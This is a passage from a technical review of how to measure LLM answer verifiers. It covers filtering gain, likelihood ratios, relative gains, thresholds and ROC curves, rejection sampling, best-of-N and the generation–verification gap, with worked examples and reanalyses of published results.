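| | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Likelihood ratio | 10 | 1.9 |
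| Share of answers accepted | 0.185 | 0.635 |
| Precision | 0.811 | 0.449 |
| Filtering gain | 0.511 | 0.149 |

T − F is 0.45 for both verifiers, so the numerator of the gain formula is also the same, 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.0945. The strict verifier's gain is more than three times as large because its denominator is 0.185, compared with 0.635 for the other verifier. Both would score 45 on the scale that Yin and colleagues use to rank verifiers.

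The strict verifier rejects half of the correct answers. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) notes that in a system that keeps generating until the verifier accepts an answer, rejecting correct answers reduces throughput but not precision. The strict verifier needs 5.4 draws on average before it accepts one, and the lenient verifier needs 1.6. Every draw has to be verified, so a stricter verifier increases the amount of verification as well as generation.

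A similar trade-off appears when the accepted answers become training data. To collect 1,000 correct answers, a researcher would need to generate about 6,700 answers with the strict verifier and 3,500 with the lenient one. But the strict verifier would also accept about 230 wrong answers, and the lenient one more than 1,200. The better choice depends on the cost of generating answers and how much wrong examples harm training, and neither the gain nor balanced accuracy includes these factors.

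One way to make a lenient verifier stricter is to ask it several times and keep only the answers it accepts every time. If the verdicts were independent, requiring four acceptances would lower F to 0.5⁴ = 0.06 but T only to 0.95⁴ = 0.81. The repeated check would then have a higher likelihood ratio (13) than the strict verifier and would keep far more of the correct answers.

Repeated verdicts on the same answer are not independent, however. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* lets the chance of a false acceptance vary between wrong answers. Some wrong answers pass nearly every time, so repeating the check does little to remove them. In the extreme case where half of the wrong answers always pass and the other half never do, F is 0.5 after one check or a hundred, and the extra checks only reject correct answers. Song and colleagues collected 64 verdicts on each answer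 from Qwen-1.5 models and found that the larger models gave nearly the same verdict every time for most answers, so asking again gains little.

Combining different verification methods is more promising. Song and colleagues compared three. In the multiple-choice method, the score is the probability that the model assigns to the word "Correct" as opposed to "Incorrect". In the other two, the model reasons about the answer in writing and then gives either a yes-or-no verdict or a mark from 1 to 10. With Qwen-2 72B on GSM8K, the methods had gains of 2.4, 2.5 and 2.1 points separately, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three. The separate gains add up to 7.0 points, so they partly overlap. Adding a filter can also reduce the gain. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, multiple choice alone had a gain of 5.3 points, which fell to 5.1 when answers also had to pass the yes-or-no check.

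### Predicted and measured gains

Verifier gain describes rejection sampling with unlimited draws, and Lu and colleagues tested whether it also predicts improvement when draws are limited. They paired 12 models, the three smallest from each of four families, in every combination of solver and verifier, for 144 pairs. Each pair did rejection sampling with up to ten attempts per problem, keeping the last answer if the verifier rejected them all. The measured and predicted improvements, each averaged over datasets, correlated considerably more strongly with ten attempts than with three.

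The formula for a single problem shows why. If a is the share of answers that the verifier accepts, the gain from at most m attempts is

p(1 − p)(T − F) × [1 − (1 − a)^(m − 1)] / a.

With one attempt, there is nothing to choose between and the gain is zero. With two, the fraction on the right equals 1, so the gain is just p(1 − p)(T − F), and verifiers with the same balanced accuracy do equally well. Their gains separate only as the number of attempts grows. For the strict and lenient verifiers above:

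| Maximum attempts | Gain, strict verifier | Gain, lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.172 | 0.129 |
| 10 | 0.430 | 0.149 |
| No limit | 0.511 | 0.149 |

After three attempts, the lenient verifier has achieved most of its eventual gain and the strict one only a third. Verifier gain therefore overstates the benefit of strict verifiers when attempts are few, and its predictions will fit poorly across verifiers with different acceptance rates until there are enough attempts for the strict ones to achieve most of their gain too. Iyengar proves a similar result for best-of-N: success with N samples is within N × F of what a verifier with the same T and no false acceptances would achieve, so false acceptances matter little while N is small.

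Lu and colleagues conclude that a single round of verification can replace compute-intensive rejection-sampling experiments. That seems right for choosing between pairs of models, but a correlation doesn't show that the predicted gains are the right size. If every measured gain were half the predicted one, the correlation would still be perfect. The evidence is also limited because each model appears in 23 of the 144 pairs, and none has more than 14 billion parameters. Because the results are averaged over datasets, they don't show how well the prediction works on any one of them.

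### Choosing the threshold

If a verifier gives graded scores, T and F depend on the threshold for accepting an answer. Both fall as the threshold rises, and plotting T against F for every threshold gives the verifier's *ROC curve*. On this plot, L is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the chosen point. The gain is largest at the threshold where this line is steepest, which may not be the threshold with the best balanced accuracy.

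Suppose a verifier scores 100 answers, 40 correct and 60 wrong, from 0 to 1:

| Threshold | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | T − F | Filtering gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 24 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Balanced accuracy is highest at 0.5, and the gain is highest at 0.7. At 0.9, the gain falls because the verifier gives its top scores to a few confident mistakes. A researcher could not predict this from the results at 0.5 and 0.7.

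In *ROC-N-Reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that the shape of the verifier's ROC curve determines the accuracy of both rejection sampling and best-of-N on a given problem. They also prove that it is generally impossible to predict either method's accuracy at high compute from its accuracy at low compute. With more compute, a system can use a stricter threshold, and its accuracy then depends on a part of the curve that barely affected the earlier results. Experiments with Qwen and Llama models on two mathematics benchmarks agreed with the theory.

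Song and colleagues found both patterns in practice. With multiple-choice scores, the gain rose and then fell as they raised the threshold, as in the table above. With marks out of 10, it kept rising. All the models they examined gave 10 more often than any other mark, so even a threshold of 10 is not a very strict filter.

They also ran knockout tournaments, where the verifier compares answers in pairs and the number of rounds replaces the threshold. The gain from each further round generally got smaller, which they attribute to the verifier being worse at judging the wrong answers that remain. Part of the decline could have a simpler cause. If the verifier prefers a correct answer to a wrong one with probability q, one round increases accuracy p by p(1 − p)(2q − 1). Once p is above one half, this gain shrinks with every round even if q stays constant.

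How a researcher sets the threshold matters as much as its level. Song and colleagues tried two ways with multiple-choice scores: keeping a fixed percentage of the answers to each problem, and keeping every answer above a fixed score. These are the gains of the Qwen-2 models on GSM8K when each checked its own answers, in percentage points:

| Model size | Base accuracy | Top 30% kept | Top 20% kept | Score of 0.7 or more | Score of 0.8 or more |
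|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2% | 4.6 | 3.4 | 3.8 | −6.6 |
| 1.5B | 48.8% | 6.1 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 7B | 76.4% | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 72B | 81.7% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.8 changes the smallest model's result from a gain of 3.8 points to a loss of 6.6. The largest model has the smallest gain in three of the columns and almost the largest in the fourth. Different columns therefore support different conclusions about whether self-verification improves with model size.

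Both ways of setting the threshold affect the measured gain. The same score can mean different things from different models, so a fixed cut-off may be strict for one and lenient for another. Keeping a fixed percentage of answers avoids this but limits the gain on hard problems. If only 5% of the answers to a problem are correct and the filter keeps the top 20%, even a perfect verifier keeps three wrong answers for every correct one.

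A study that uses the same answers to pick the best threshold and to report the gain also tends to overestimate that gain, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually high partly by luck. Song and colleagues say that they report results at the best thresholds, which they give as the top 20% for multiple choice. In their full results, however, keeping the top 30% gives a larger gain for 20 of their 21 models on GSM8K. The top 20% was therefore usually not the best threshold there, so any overestimate is probably small. They suggest finding the threshold on a small model and reusing it for larger ones, but caution that the best threshold for one task may not suit another.

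*Give Up to Get More* (2026) sets each reward model's threshold so that a chosen share of the wrong answers in a calibration sample would pass. It then reports the true acceptance rate (T) and false acceptance rate (F) on other problems, over 20 random splits. Aiming for the same F makes verifiers easier to compare, because when F and base accuracy are equal, the verifier with the higher T has the larger gain. The calibration has to use wrong answers from the generator whose answers will be filtered, because a threshold that stops 95% of a weak model's mistakes may stop a much smaller share of a strong model's.

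## Relative gains and the choice of denominator

A generator that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point from filtering, however good the verifier is, while one that is right 10% of the time could gain 90 points. Song and colleagues raise this objection to their own measure, and add that the few mistakes of a very accurate generator are likely to be subtle, so removing even some of them may take a strong verifier. They therefore also define a *relative* gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the most the generator could have gained on it.

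For a single problem and a yes-or-no verifier, this *headroom-relative gain* is

(precision − p) / (1 − p),

which is the share of the error rate that filtering removes. One can also divide by the starting accuracy, which gives the *base-relative gain*, (precision − p) / p. In the multiplication example, filtering raises accuracy from 0.40 to 0.60. Errors fall by a third and accuracy rises by half, so the headroom-relative gain is 0.33 and the base-relative gain is 0.50.

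Researchers use "relative" for both gains divided by headroom and gains divided by base accuracy, sometimes in the same paper. Song and colleagues divide by headroom in their definition, but divide by base accuracy when they report a "50% - 300% improvement in accuracy" on Sudoku puzzles. Papers that cite relative gains also tend to drop the word. Song and colleagues found that the headroom-relative gain rises with training compute but the absolute gain does not. Motwani and colleagues cite this as a finding about "the gap", and Lu and colleagues discuss an apparent conflict between it and their own results, which are absolute gains.

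If answers are marked on a scale, the base-relative gain also depends on where the scale starts. Suppose filtering raises the average mark of a set of stories from 4 to 5 on a scale of 1 to 10. The headroom-relative gain is 1/6 and the base-relative gain is 1/4. If the same scale is renumbered from 0 to 9, the average rises from 3 to 4, so the headroom-relative gain is still 1/6 but the base-relative gain becomes 1/3.

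### Opposite trends from one verifier

These are both relative gains for the verifier from the previous section with T = 0.9 and F = 0.3:

| Base accuracy | Precision | Filtering gain | Headroom-relative gain | Base-relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.17 | 1.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.563 | 0.263 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 0.064 | 0.64 | 0.07 |

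The verifier is the same in every row, yet it seems to get better down one column and worse down the next. Dividing the formula for the filtering gain by 1 − p or by p shows why:

headroom-relative gain = p(L − 1) / (1 + p(L − 1))

base-relative gain = (1 − p)(L − 1) / (1 + p(L − 1)).

For any verifier better than chance, as base accuracy rises, the headroom-relative gain rises from 0 towards 1 − 1/L and the base-relative gain falls from L − 1 towards 0. With L = 3, the headroom-relative gain stays below 0.67 and the base-relative gain stays below 2.

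When a filter rejects a wrong answer, the system has to draw another, which is only as likely to be right as any other answer from that generator. If the generator is weak, the replacement will usually be wrong too. The share of mistakes that filtering fixes therefore depends on the generator's accuracy, so dividing the gain by headroom doesn't give a constant.

The headroom-relative gain therefore overcorrects. When L is fixed, it rises with base accuracy even though the verifier is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A verifier with L = 3 has a headroom-relative gain of 0.375 at a base accuracy of 0.3, and a much worse verifier, with L = 1.67, has the same gain at a base accuracy of 0.9. The absolute gain of a filter with a fixed L shrinks once base accuracy passes the point where that gain is largest. Such a filter would therefore also show the pattern that Song and colleagues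 find surprising, in which absolute gains do not correlate positively with generation accuracy. They take this pattern as a reason to prefer the relative gap.

For a single problem and generator, the choice of denominator can't change the ranking of verifiers, because every gain is divided by the same number. The choice matters when the generator or the task changes, which is when researchers want a relative measure.

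Physics teachers have had a similar dispute for decades. They call the headroom-relative gain *normalised gain* and use it to compare classes that take the same test before and after a course. In an example from Hake's *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*, a class that improved by 19 points from a starting average of 44% achieved 34% of its possible gain. Hake favoured the measure because it did not correlate with starting scores in his survey of courses, whereas the absolute gain did. However, in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) compared normalised gain with Cohen's d, which divides the improvement by the standard deviation of the scores. They examined 4,551 students in 89 courses and concluded that normalised gain favours groups with high starting scores. They also cite a study in which men had larger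 gains than women on normalised gain but on none of the other measures. The bias is in the same direction as in the table, though its cause may be different for students than for filters.

### Sudoku puzzles

Song and colleagues tested self-verification on 288 Sudoku puzzles, each a four-by-four grid with one solution. They chose Sudoku because, for grids of arbitrary size, solving a puzzle is computationally hard and checking a solution is easy. The models reasoned in writing both to solve the puzzles and to judge the solutions. These are the results for the Qwen-2 models and for one Llama model. The last column divides the gain by base accuracy:

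| Model | Base accuracy | Filtering gain (points) | Published relative gap | Base-relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 0.66% | −0.09 | −0.15% | −14% |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 0.62% | 0.04 | −0.61% | 6% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 2.09% | −0.07 | −0.01% | −3% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 8.82% | 16.99 | 20.81% | 193% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.68% | 5.50 | 6.87% | 327% |

Only the largest Qwen-2 model gains noticeably from self-improvement on Sudoku. Song and colleagues had expected self-improvement to be easier on Sudoku than on school mathematics, where much smaller models gain. They suggest that checking a Sudoku still takes some reasoning and planning, and that most models were trained on examples of checked mathematics but not of checked Sudokus.

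Whether Qwen-2 72B or Llama-3.1 70B benefits more depends on the denominator used for relative gain. Qwen's gain is three times as large by both the absolute measure and the published relative measure, but Llama's gain is larger relative to its starting accuracy.

The denominator matters just as much when one model does two tasks. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, Qwen-2 72B has a base accuracy of 81.69% and gains 2.51 points from filtering with its own written yes-or-no verdicts. The absolute gain on Sudoku is nearly seven times as large, and the base-relative gain is about 60 times as large, at 193% against 3%. Yet the published relative gaps are almost identical, at 20.81% for Sudoku and 20.16% for GSM8K. From the relative gaps alone, a reader would conclude that the model checks both kinds of answer about equally well. The base-relative gains alone would instead lead a reader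 to conclude that it can hardly check mathematics at all.

### Mean of ratios and ratio of means

The average headroom on Sudoku for Qwen-2 72B is 100 − 8.82 = 91.18 points, and 16.99 is 18.6% of that, not 20.81%. The difference most likely comes from the order of averaging. Song and colleagues' definition calculates a ratio for each problem and then averages the ratios, whereas 16.99 / 91.18 divides the average gain by the average headroom. *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (2014), a guide for physics teachers, calls these the "average of gains" and the "gain of averages". It gives the gain of averages as Hake's official definition but notes that many researchers use the average of gains.

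The ratio of means is also an average of the per-problem ratios, but it weights each problem by its headroom. Suppose a test has two problems, with base accuracies of 0.1 and 0.9, and the verifier has T = 0.9 and F = 0.3 on both. The headroom-relative gains are 0.17 and 0.64, so the mean of ratios is 0.40. The average gain is 0.107 and the average headroom is 0.5, so the ratio of means is 0.21. It is lower because the harder problem, which has the smaller relative gain, has nine times the headroom and therefore nine times the weight.

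The ratio of means and the mean of the per-problem ratios are identical if every problem has the same base accuracy. Zu (2026), in *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial-Achievement Spectrum*, proves the equivalent for students who start with the same score. The two results differ when base accuracy varies, and can have opposite signs. Suppose filtering raises accuracy from 0.50 to 0.60 on one problem and lowers it from 0.98 to 0.94 on another. The average gain is 3 percentage points and the ratio of means is 0.12, but the per-problem ratios are 0.2 and −2.0, with a mean of −0.9.

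Both averages are valid. The ratio of means is the fraction by which filtering reduces the error rate on the whole test, which is probably what a user of the system cares about. The mean of ratios takes that fraction for each problem separately and averages the results, so problems with hardly any errors count as much as the others.

### A check on the published tables

Song and colleagues publish one table of gains and one of relative gaps for 21 models on GSM8K. Dividing each gain by the model's headroom shows which average the relative gaps use. Qwen-2 7B, for example, has a base accuracy of 76.42%, which leaves 23.58 points of headroom:

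| Verification method | Filtering gain (points) | Gain divided by 23.58 | Published relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, top 30% kept | 4.69 | 19.9% | 19.89% |
| Multiple choice, score of 0.8 or more | 2.17 | 9.2% | 9.18% |
| Written yes-or-no verdict | 2.36 | 10.0% | 16.46% |
| Written mark of 8 or more out of 10 | 1.97 | 8.4% | 13.73% |
| Tournament, five rounds | 3.86 | 16.4% | 17.17% |

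Only the multiple-choice figures are ratios of means. With the top 30% of answers kept, the published relative gap on multiple-choice questions matches the ratio of means, within rounding, for all but four of the 21 models. The figures for those four, the Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 models, also fit a ratio of means, but with base accuracies one to two points lower than those in the table, perhaps from a separate run.

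The relative gaps for written verdicts and tournaments are probably means of ratios, as in the definition, though confirming this would take the accuracies on individual problems. They can't all be ratios of means, because when Qwen-1.5 7B keeps answers with a mark of 9 or more, its gain is +0.70 points but its relative gap is −0.35%. Average headroom is always positive, so dividing a positive gain by it can't give a negative result.

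Published relative gaps are therefore an unsafe basis for comparing verification methods. For Qwen-2 7B, the multiple-choice cut-off of 0.8 has a larger gain than the written marks (2.17 points against 1.97), but its relative gap is a third smaller. For the 72B model, keeping the top 30% by multiple choice and filtering by yes-or-no verdicts have similar gains, 2.39 and 2.51 points, but relative gaps of 13.07% and 20.16%. If both were calculated as the ratio of means, the relative gaps would be 13.1% and 13.7%. Comparing models within one column is safer, because every figure in the column appears to use the same average.

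Nissen and colleagues report that the two averages are nearly always within 5% of each other in classrooms. For Qwen-2 7B's yes-or-no verdicts, the published figure is 64% higher than the ratio of means. A model's accuracy probably varies much more between problems than starting scores vary between students, with many problems the model almost always gets right.

### Zero and near-zero denominators

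If a generator solves a problem every time, the headroom and the gain are both zero, so the headroom-relative gain is 0/0. The base-relative gain is also 0/0 when the generator never finds a correct answer. Averaging over problems therefore requires a rule for these cases, which Song and colleagues' definition does not include. Suppose a model always solves 60 of 100 problems, and filtering removes 30% of the errors on each of the other 40. The mean headroom-relative gain is 0.30 if the researcher drops the 60 problems and 0.12 if each of them counts as zero. Dropping them also means that a strong model and a weak one are averaged over different problems.

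A perfect starting score makes the denominator of normalised gain zero. *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025), which studies AI tutoring in physics, gives this as a reason to calculate the gain from class averages, which are almost never perfect. A ratio of means over a whole test set avoids the problem in the same way.

Near-zero denominators are harder to notice. Song and colleagues sample 128 answers per problem. If a model's true accuracy on a problem is 99%, there is a 28% chance that all 128 are correct, which makes the ratio undefined. When exactly one answer is wrong and the verifier accepts about half of the correct ones, the headroom-relative gain is 1 if the verifier rejects the wrong answer and about −1 if it accepts it. That single verdict changes the ratio by about 2, compared with about 0.02 for one verdict on a problem that the model solves half the time.

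Relative losses can be much larger than this because the ratio has a maximum of 1 but no minimum. On Sudoku, Llama-3 70B has a base accuracy of 1.63%, a gain of −0.84 percentage points and a published relative gap of −36.12%. If this figure follows the definition, the model must have solved at least one puzzle on more than 95% of its attempts, because accuracies with that average could not otherwise produce such a large loss. A single puzzle could account for most of the loss. If the model solved a puzzle on 127 of 128 attempts and the filter kept only the wrong answer, the ratio for that puzzle would be −127. This would lower the average ratio over 288 puzzles by 44 percentage points, but the absolute gain by only 0.3 points.

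Marx and Cummings proposed a remedy for classroom test scores called *normalised change*, which Nissen and colleagues describe. It divides improvements by headroom and losses by the starting score, so it always lies between −1 and 1. In the example where accuracy falls from 0.98 to 0.94, the score is −0.04 instead of −2, and the average over the two problems becomes +0.08. Normalised change still depends on base accuracy, because it still divides improvements by headroom.

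Even when the arithmetic works, headroom may be the wrong limit because it includes problems for which the generator never produces a correct answer, and no verifier could help with those. The recovered share avoids this by dividing the gain by the difference between coverage and base accuracy.

### The likelihood ratio as a comparison measure

The formula for the likelihood ratio, L = T/F, does not contain p, so it needs no denominator to correct for base accuracy. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on building reliable systems from unreliable models, makes this ratio the central measure of a verifier. In the table for the verifier with T = 0.9 and F = 0.3, acceptance triples the odds of a correct answer in every row, so the improvements are equal on a logarithmic scale of odds. The odds rise from 1:9 to 1:3 in the top row and from 9:1 to 27:1 in the bottom row.

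L can also be recovered from the two relative gains on a problem:

L = (1 + base-relative gain) / (1 − headroom-relative gain).

For the multiplication example this is 1.5 / 0.67 = 2.25, as before. As stated earlier, the base-relative gain is close to L − 1 when correct answers are very rare, and the headroom-relative gain is close to 1 − 1/L when errors are very rare. Each relative gain is therefore a reasonable measure of the verifier at one end of the range, but both depend heavily on the generator in between.

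GPT-4o's verdicts on the 2025 AIME solutions, which Liang and colleagues published, show how much difference this makes. These figures use the judge's true positive and true negative rates from their table, with all problems pooled:

| Generator | Base accuracy | L | Filtering gain | Headroom-relative gain | Base-relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B | 35.0% | 1.46 | 0.090 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
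| Polaris-4B | 75.4% | 1.30 | 0.045 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

By headroom-relative gain, GPT-4o judges solutions from Polaris, the stronger model, better than it judges the weaker model's. L gives the opposite ranking, because GPT-4o's acceptance is weaker evidence that a solution is correct when the solution comes from Polaris. The other two gains are also lower for Polaris, but they exaggerate the difference.

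L still changes if the generator's mistakes become harder to detect. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong mathematics answers and 83% of Qwen3-32B's. Since T can't exceed 1, Qwen2.5-72B's L was at most 3.1 with the weaker generator and 1.2 with the stronger one. A comparison measure should reflect this difference in how useful the verdicts are.

L can be especially low when a model checks its own answers. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* cites a test of 14 open models, which on average missed 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when they came from an outside source. At that rate, L is at most 1.55 in self-verification.

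L is hard to estimate for strict verifiers, and a very low false positive rate can keep it high even if a verifier rejects many correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, gives figures for two verifiers. A general language model judging answers to the MATH-500 benchmark had a false positive rate of 33.6% and rejected 16.2% of correct answers, so its L is about 2.5. A stricter verifier, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, had a false positive rate of 2.0% but rejected 39.2% of correct answers, so its L is about 30. These figures do not show which verifier is better, because the test sets were different and the wrong answers in AceMath's were artificially corrupted. In a test set with 100 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 2% means that the verifier accepted two of them. Accepting one more would reduce AceMath's L to 20, accepting one fewer would raise it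 to 61, and accepting none would make it infinite.

A verifier with an infinite L can still be of little use. If it accepts one in a thousand correct answers and no wrong ones, its L is infinite, but a generator that is right half the time would need to produce 2,000 answers on average to get one accepted. Reporting T alongside L reveals such cases, and anyone who also knows p can then calculate F, all three gains and the share of answers accepted.

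## Correct answers generated but not selected

Unlike headroom, the selection shortfall (coverage minus the accuracy of the selected answer) leaves out problems for which the generator never produces a correct answer. The *recovered share* turns the same comparison into a proportion:

recovered share = (selected accuracy − base accuracy) / (coverage − base accuracy).

It is 0 if selection does no better than submitting a single sample, and 1 if the verifier picks a correct answer whenever there is one. It follows that

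shortfall = (1 − recovered share) × (coverage − base accuracy),

so a shortfall can be large because selection is poor or because sampling turned up many extra correct answers.

### Weaver

Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the shortfall the generation–verification gap and use it to evaluate Weaver, which combines the scores of 33 reward models and language-model judges. These verifiers differ widely in accuracy, so Weaver weights their scores, estimating the weights mostly from how often pairs of verifiers agree. If two verifiers make independent errors, their rate of agreement depends only on their true and false positive rates and on the proportion of answers that are correct. The researchers estimate that proportion from labels for 1% of the test set.

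The generator, Llama 3.3 70B, answered each question 100 times. Averaged over four tests (MATH500, GPQA Diamond and two versions of the general-knowledge test MMLU), its first answer was right 68.4% of the time and coverage was 91.9%. That leaves 23.5 points for a selector to recover:

| Selector | Accuracy | Shortfall (points) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted average of ten reward models | 69.1% | 22.8 | 3% |
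| Majority vote | 72.2% | 19.7 | 16% |
| Best single reward model on a public ranking | 72.7% | 19.2 | 18% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 4.2 | 82% |

A self-verification method recovered practically nothing. On each of the four tests, its accuracy was within 0.6 points of the first answer's.

Every selector in the table chose from the same answers, so coverage is the same for all of them and each extra point of accuracy reduces the shortfall by one point. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report closing the gap by 12.8 points for an 8-billion-parameter generator and 16.0 points for a 70-billion-parameter one. These figures are Weaver's gains in accuracy over majority voting, and they don't show which generator has the larger remaining shortfall.

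Weaver's shortfall is larger on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, than on MATH500 (8.9 points versus 5.2) because sampling added more coverage there (38 points versus 21). Weaver recovered nearly the same share of that added coverage on both tests, 77% on GPQA Diamond and 75% on MATH500.

The GPQA result may not carry over to other questions. Iyengar reanalysed answers and scores that the Weaver team released, including 646 GPQA questions answered by the older Llama-3.1-70B. The answer with the highest Weaver score was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% from a single call to a randomly chosen judge. On MATH-500, the Weaver score did much better than the judges.

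Coverage also includes lucky answers. A generator that picks at random among four options has a coverage of 94% after ten samples, and three of the four tests above are multiple-choice. Bad reasoning can also lead to the right number on open questions. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) had GPT-5.4 check one solution with a correct answer for each of 195 geometry problems, without telling it that the answers were correct. It judged the reasoning adequate in only 12. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they examined. However, about 12% of the rejections concerned details of the figure that the text description did not settle, so some may be too harsh. A verifier that rejects a right answer because the argument for it is invalid adds to the measured shortfall, even if the user would want it rejected.

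### The shortfall grows with the number of samples

Suppose a verifier gives yes-or-no verdicts, and the system submits a random accepted answer, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all. Let a be the probability that a sampled answer is both correct and accepted, which is pT, and let s be the probability that the verifier accepts it at all, which is pT + (1 − p)F. Iyengar proves that for one problem and N independent samples, the probability of submitting a correct answer is

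S_N = (a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N].

The part in brackets is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one answer, and a/s is precision.

With p = 0.3, T = 0.9 and F = 0.3, a is 0.27, s is 0.48 and precision is 0.5625:

| Samples | Coverage | Success | Shortfall | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.410 | 0.100 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.760 | 0.521 | 0.239 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.942 | 0.559 | 0.383 | 0.40 |
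| 16 | 0.997 | 0.562 | 0.434 | 0.38 |

The shortfall grows from 0.24 at 4 samples to 0.43 at 16, even though the verifier is the same and the system is slightly more accurate. After 4 samples, the chance that the verifier has accepted nothing is only 7%, so more samples can add little to success. But there is still a 24% chance that no answer is correct, so coverage can rise much further.

As N increases, coverage approaches 1 and success approaches precision, so the shortfall approaches 1 − precision, or 0.44. This is the headroom minus the filtering gain. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derive the same limit as

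(1 − p) × (1 − pJ/s),

where J is Youden's J, T − F. A higher J reduces the loss, but so does a lower acceptance rate s. The strict and lenient verifiers compared earlier both have a J of 0.45, yet their shortfalls approach 0.19 and 0.55.

The recovered share also depends on the number of samples. Suppose the system submits one of the samples at random, instead of nothing, when the verifier rejects them all. With two samples, selection gains p(1 − p)(T − F) and coverage exceeds base accuracy by p(1 − p). The recovered share is therefore T − F, whatever the base accuracy. With unlimited samples, it is (precision − p) / (1 − p), the headroom-relative gain. In the example, the share falls from 0.60 with two samples to 0.375 with unlimited samples. The recovered share therefore measures only the verifier when there are two samples, but also depends heavily on the generator when there are a hundred.

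When a model generates only one answer per problem, a verifier that can only withhold answers cannot increase the share of problems solved. In Iyengar's example, a coding agent resolved 32.5% of software issues on its first attempt. Discarding the attempts that a language-model verifier scored below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because the verifier also rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt to replace them.

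A more precise verifier, by contrast, is most useful when there are many samples. Iyengar compared a single judge's verdict with the majority verdict from nine calls to randomly chosen judges. On GPQA, the extra calls added 1.2 points of accuracy with 4 samples and 4.8 points with 64. On MATH-500, they made almost no difference because a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Errors this widely shared also conflict with Weaver's assumption of independence.

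Yue and Qu measured how the shortfall grows with more samples on 441 hard geometry problems. Their generator was a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, and their selector chose the answer whose samples had the highest total score from a trained verifier. Going from 8 to 16 samples raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9% but selected accuracy only from 37.9% to 38.0%, so the shortfall grew by 8.5 points. When the correct answer appeared just once among the 16 samples, the selector chose it 5% of the time, compared with 76% when it appeared at least three times. Problems first answered correctly after the eighth sample tend to have few correct samples, which helps explain why the extra coverage barely raised selected accuracy.

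### Graded scores and the ROC curve

For best-of-N with graded scores, Iyengar's formula divides the scores into bands. It multiplies the probability that the top score among N answers falls in each band by the share of that band's answers that are correct, then adds the products across all bands.

The earlier example of 100 scored answers, 40 of them correct, divides into four bands:

| Score | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
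|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 6 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 14 | 4 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 14 | 14 | 0.50 |
| Below 0.5 | 6 | 36 | 0.14 |

If ties within a score band are broken at random, accuracy rises from 0.40 with one sample to 0.52 with two and 0.60 with five, then falls to 0.54 with 16 and 0.50 with 32. The top score is 0.9 or more 47% of the time with five samples and 87% of the time with 16, but only half of the answers in that band are correct. Coverage is 0.92 with five samples and nearly 1 with 16.

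The ROC curve, which plots T against F for every threshold, contains all the information about the verifier that this calculation needs. Dorner and colleagues express best-of-N accuracy as an integral over the curve:

accuracy = 1 − N(1 − p) ∫ ψ(F)^(N − 1) dF,

where F runs from 0 to 1 and ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)). Selection fails when a wrong answer outscores all the others. Each of the N answers is wrong with probability 1 − p, and ψ is the probability that another answer scores below it. For a perfect verifier, T is 1 everywhere and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is coverage.

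With two samples, the formula simplifies to p + p(1 − p)(2A − 1), where A is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. The recovered share is 2A − 1. With unlimited samples, accuracy depends only on the slope of the curve at its bottom-left corner, where the threshold is so high that the verifier accepts almost nothing. If the curve starts at the origin, accuracy approaches the precision formula with this slope in place of the likelihood ratio L. In the example, the slope is 0.15 / 0.10 = 1.5, which gives the limit of 0.50.

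Accuracy with few samples is therefore a poor guide to accuracy with many. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for any verifier whose accuracy levels off below 1, other verifiers give almost identical results up to any chosen number of samples but eventually reach an accuracy of 0 or 1. If the curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right, more samples can't reduce accuracy, but early results still can't rule out an eventual accuracy of 1. The curve in the example isn't concave, because its slope rises from 1.5 to 5.25 between the top two bands.

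Rejection sampling has the same limit as best-of-N and, if the ROC curve is concave, is at least as accurate for the same average number of draws. It draws until an answer scores high enough, while best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer from a fixed number of draws.

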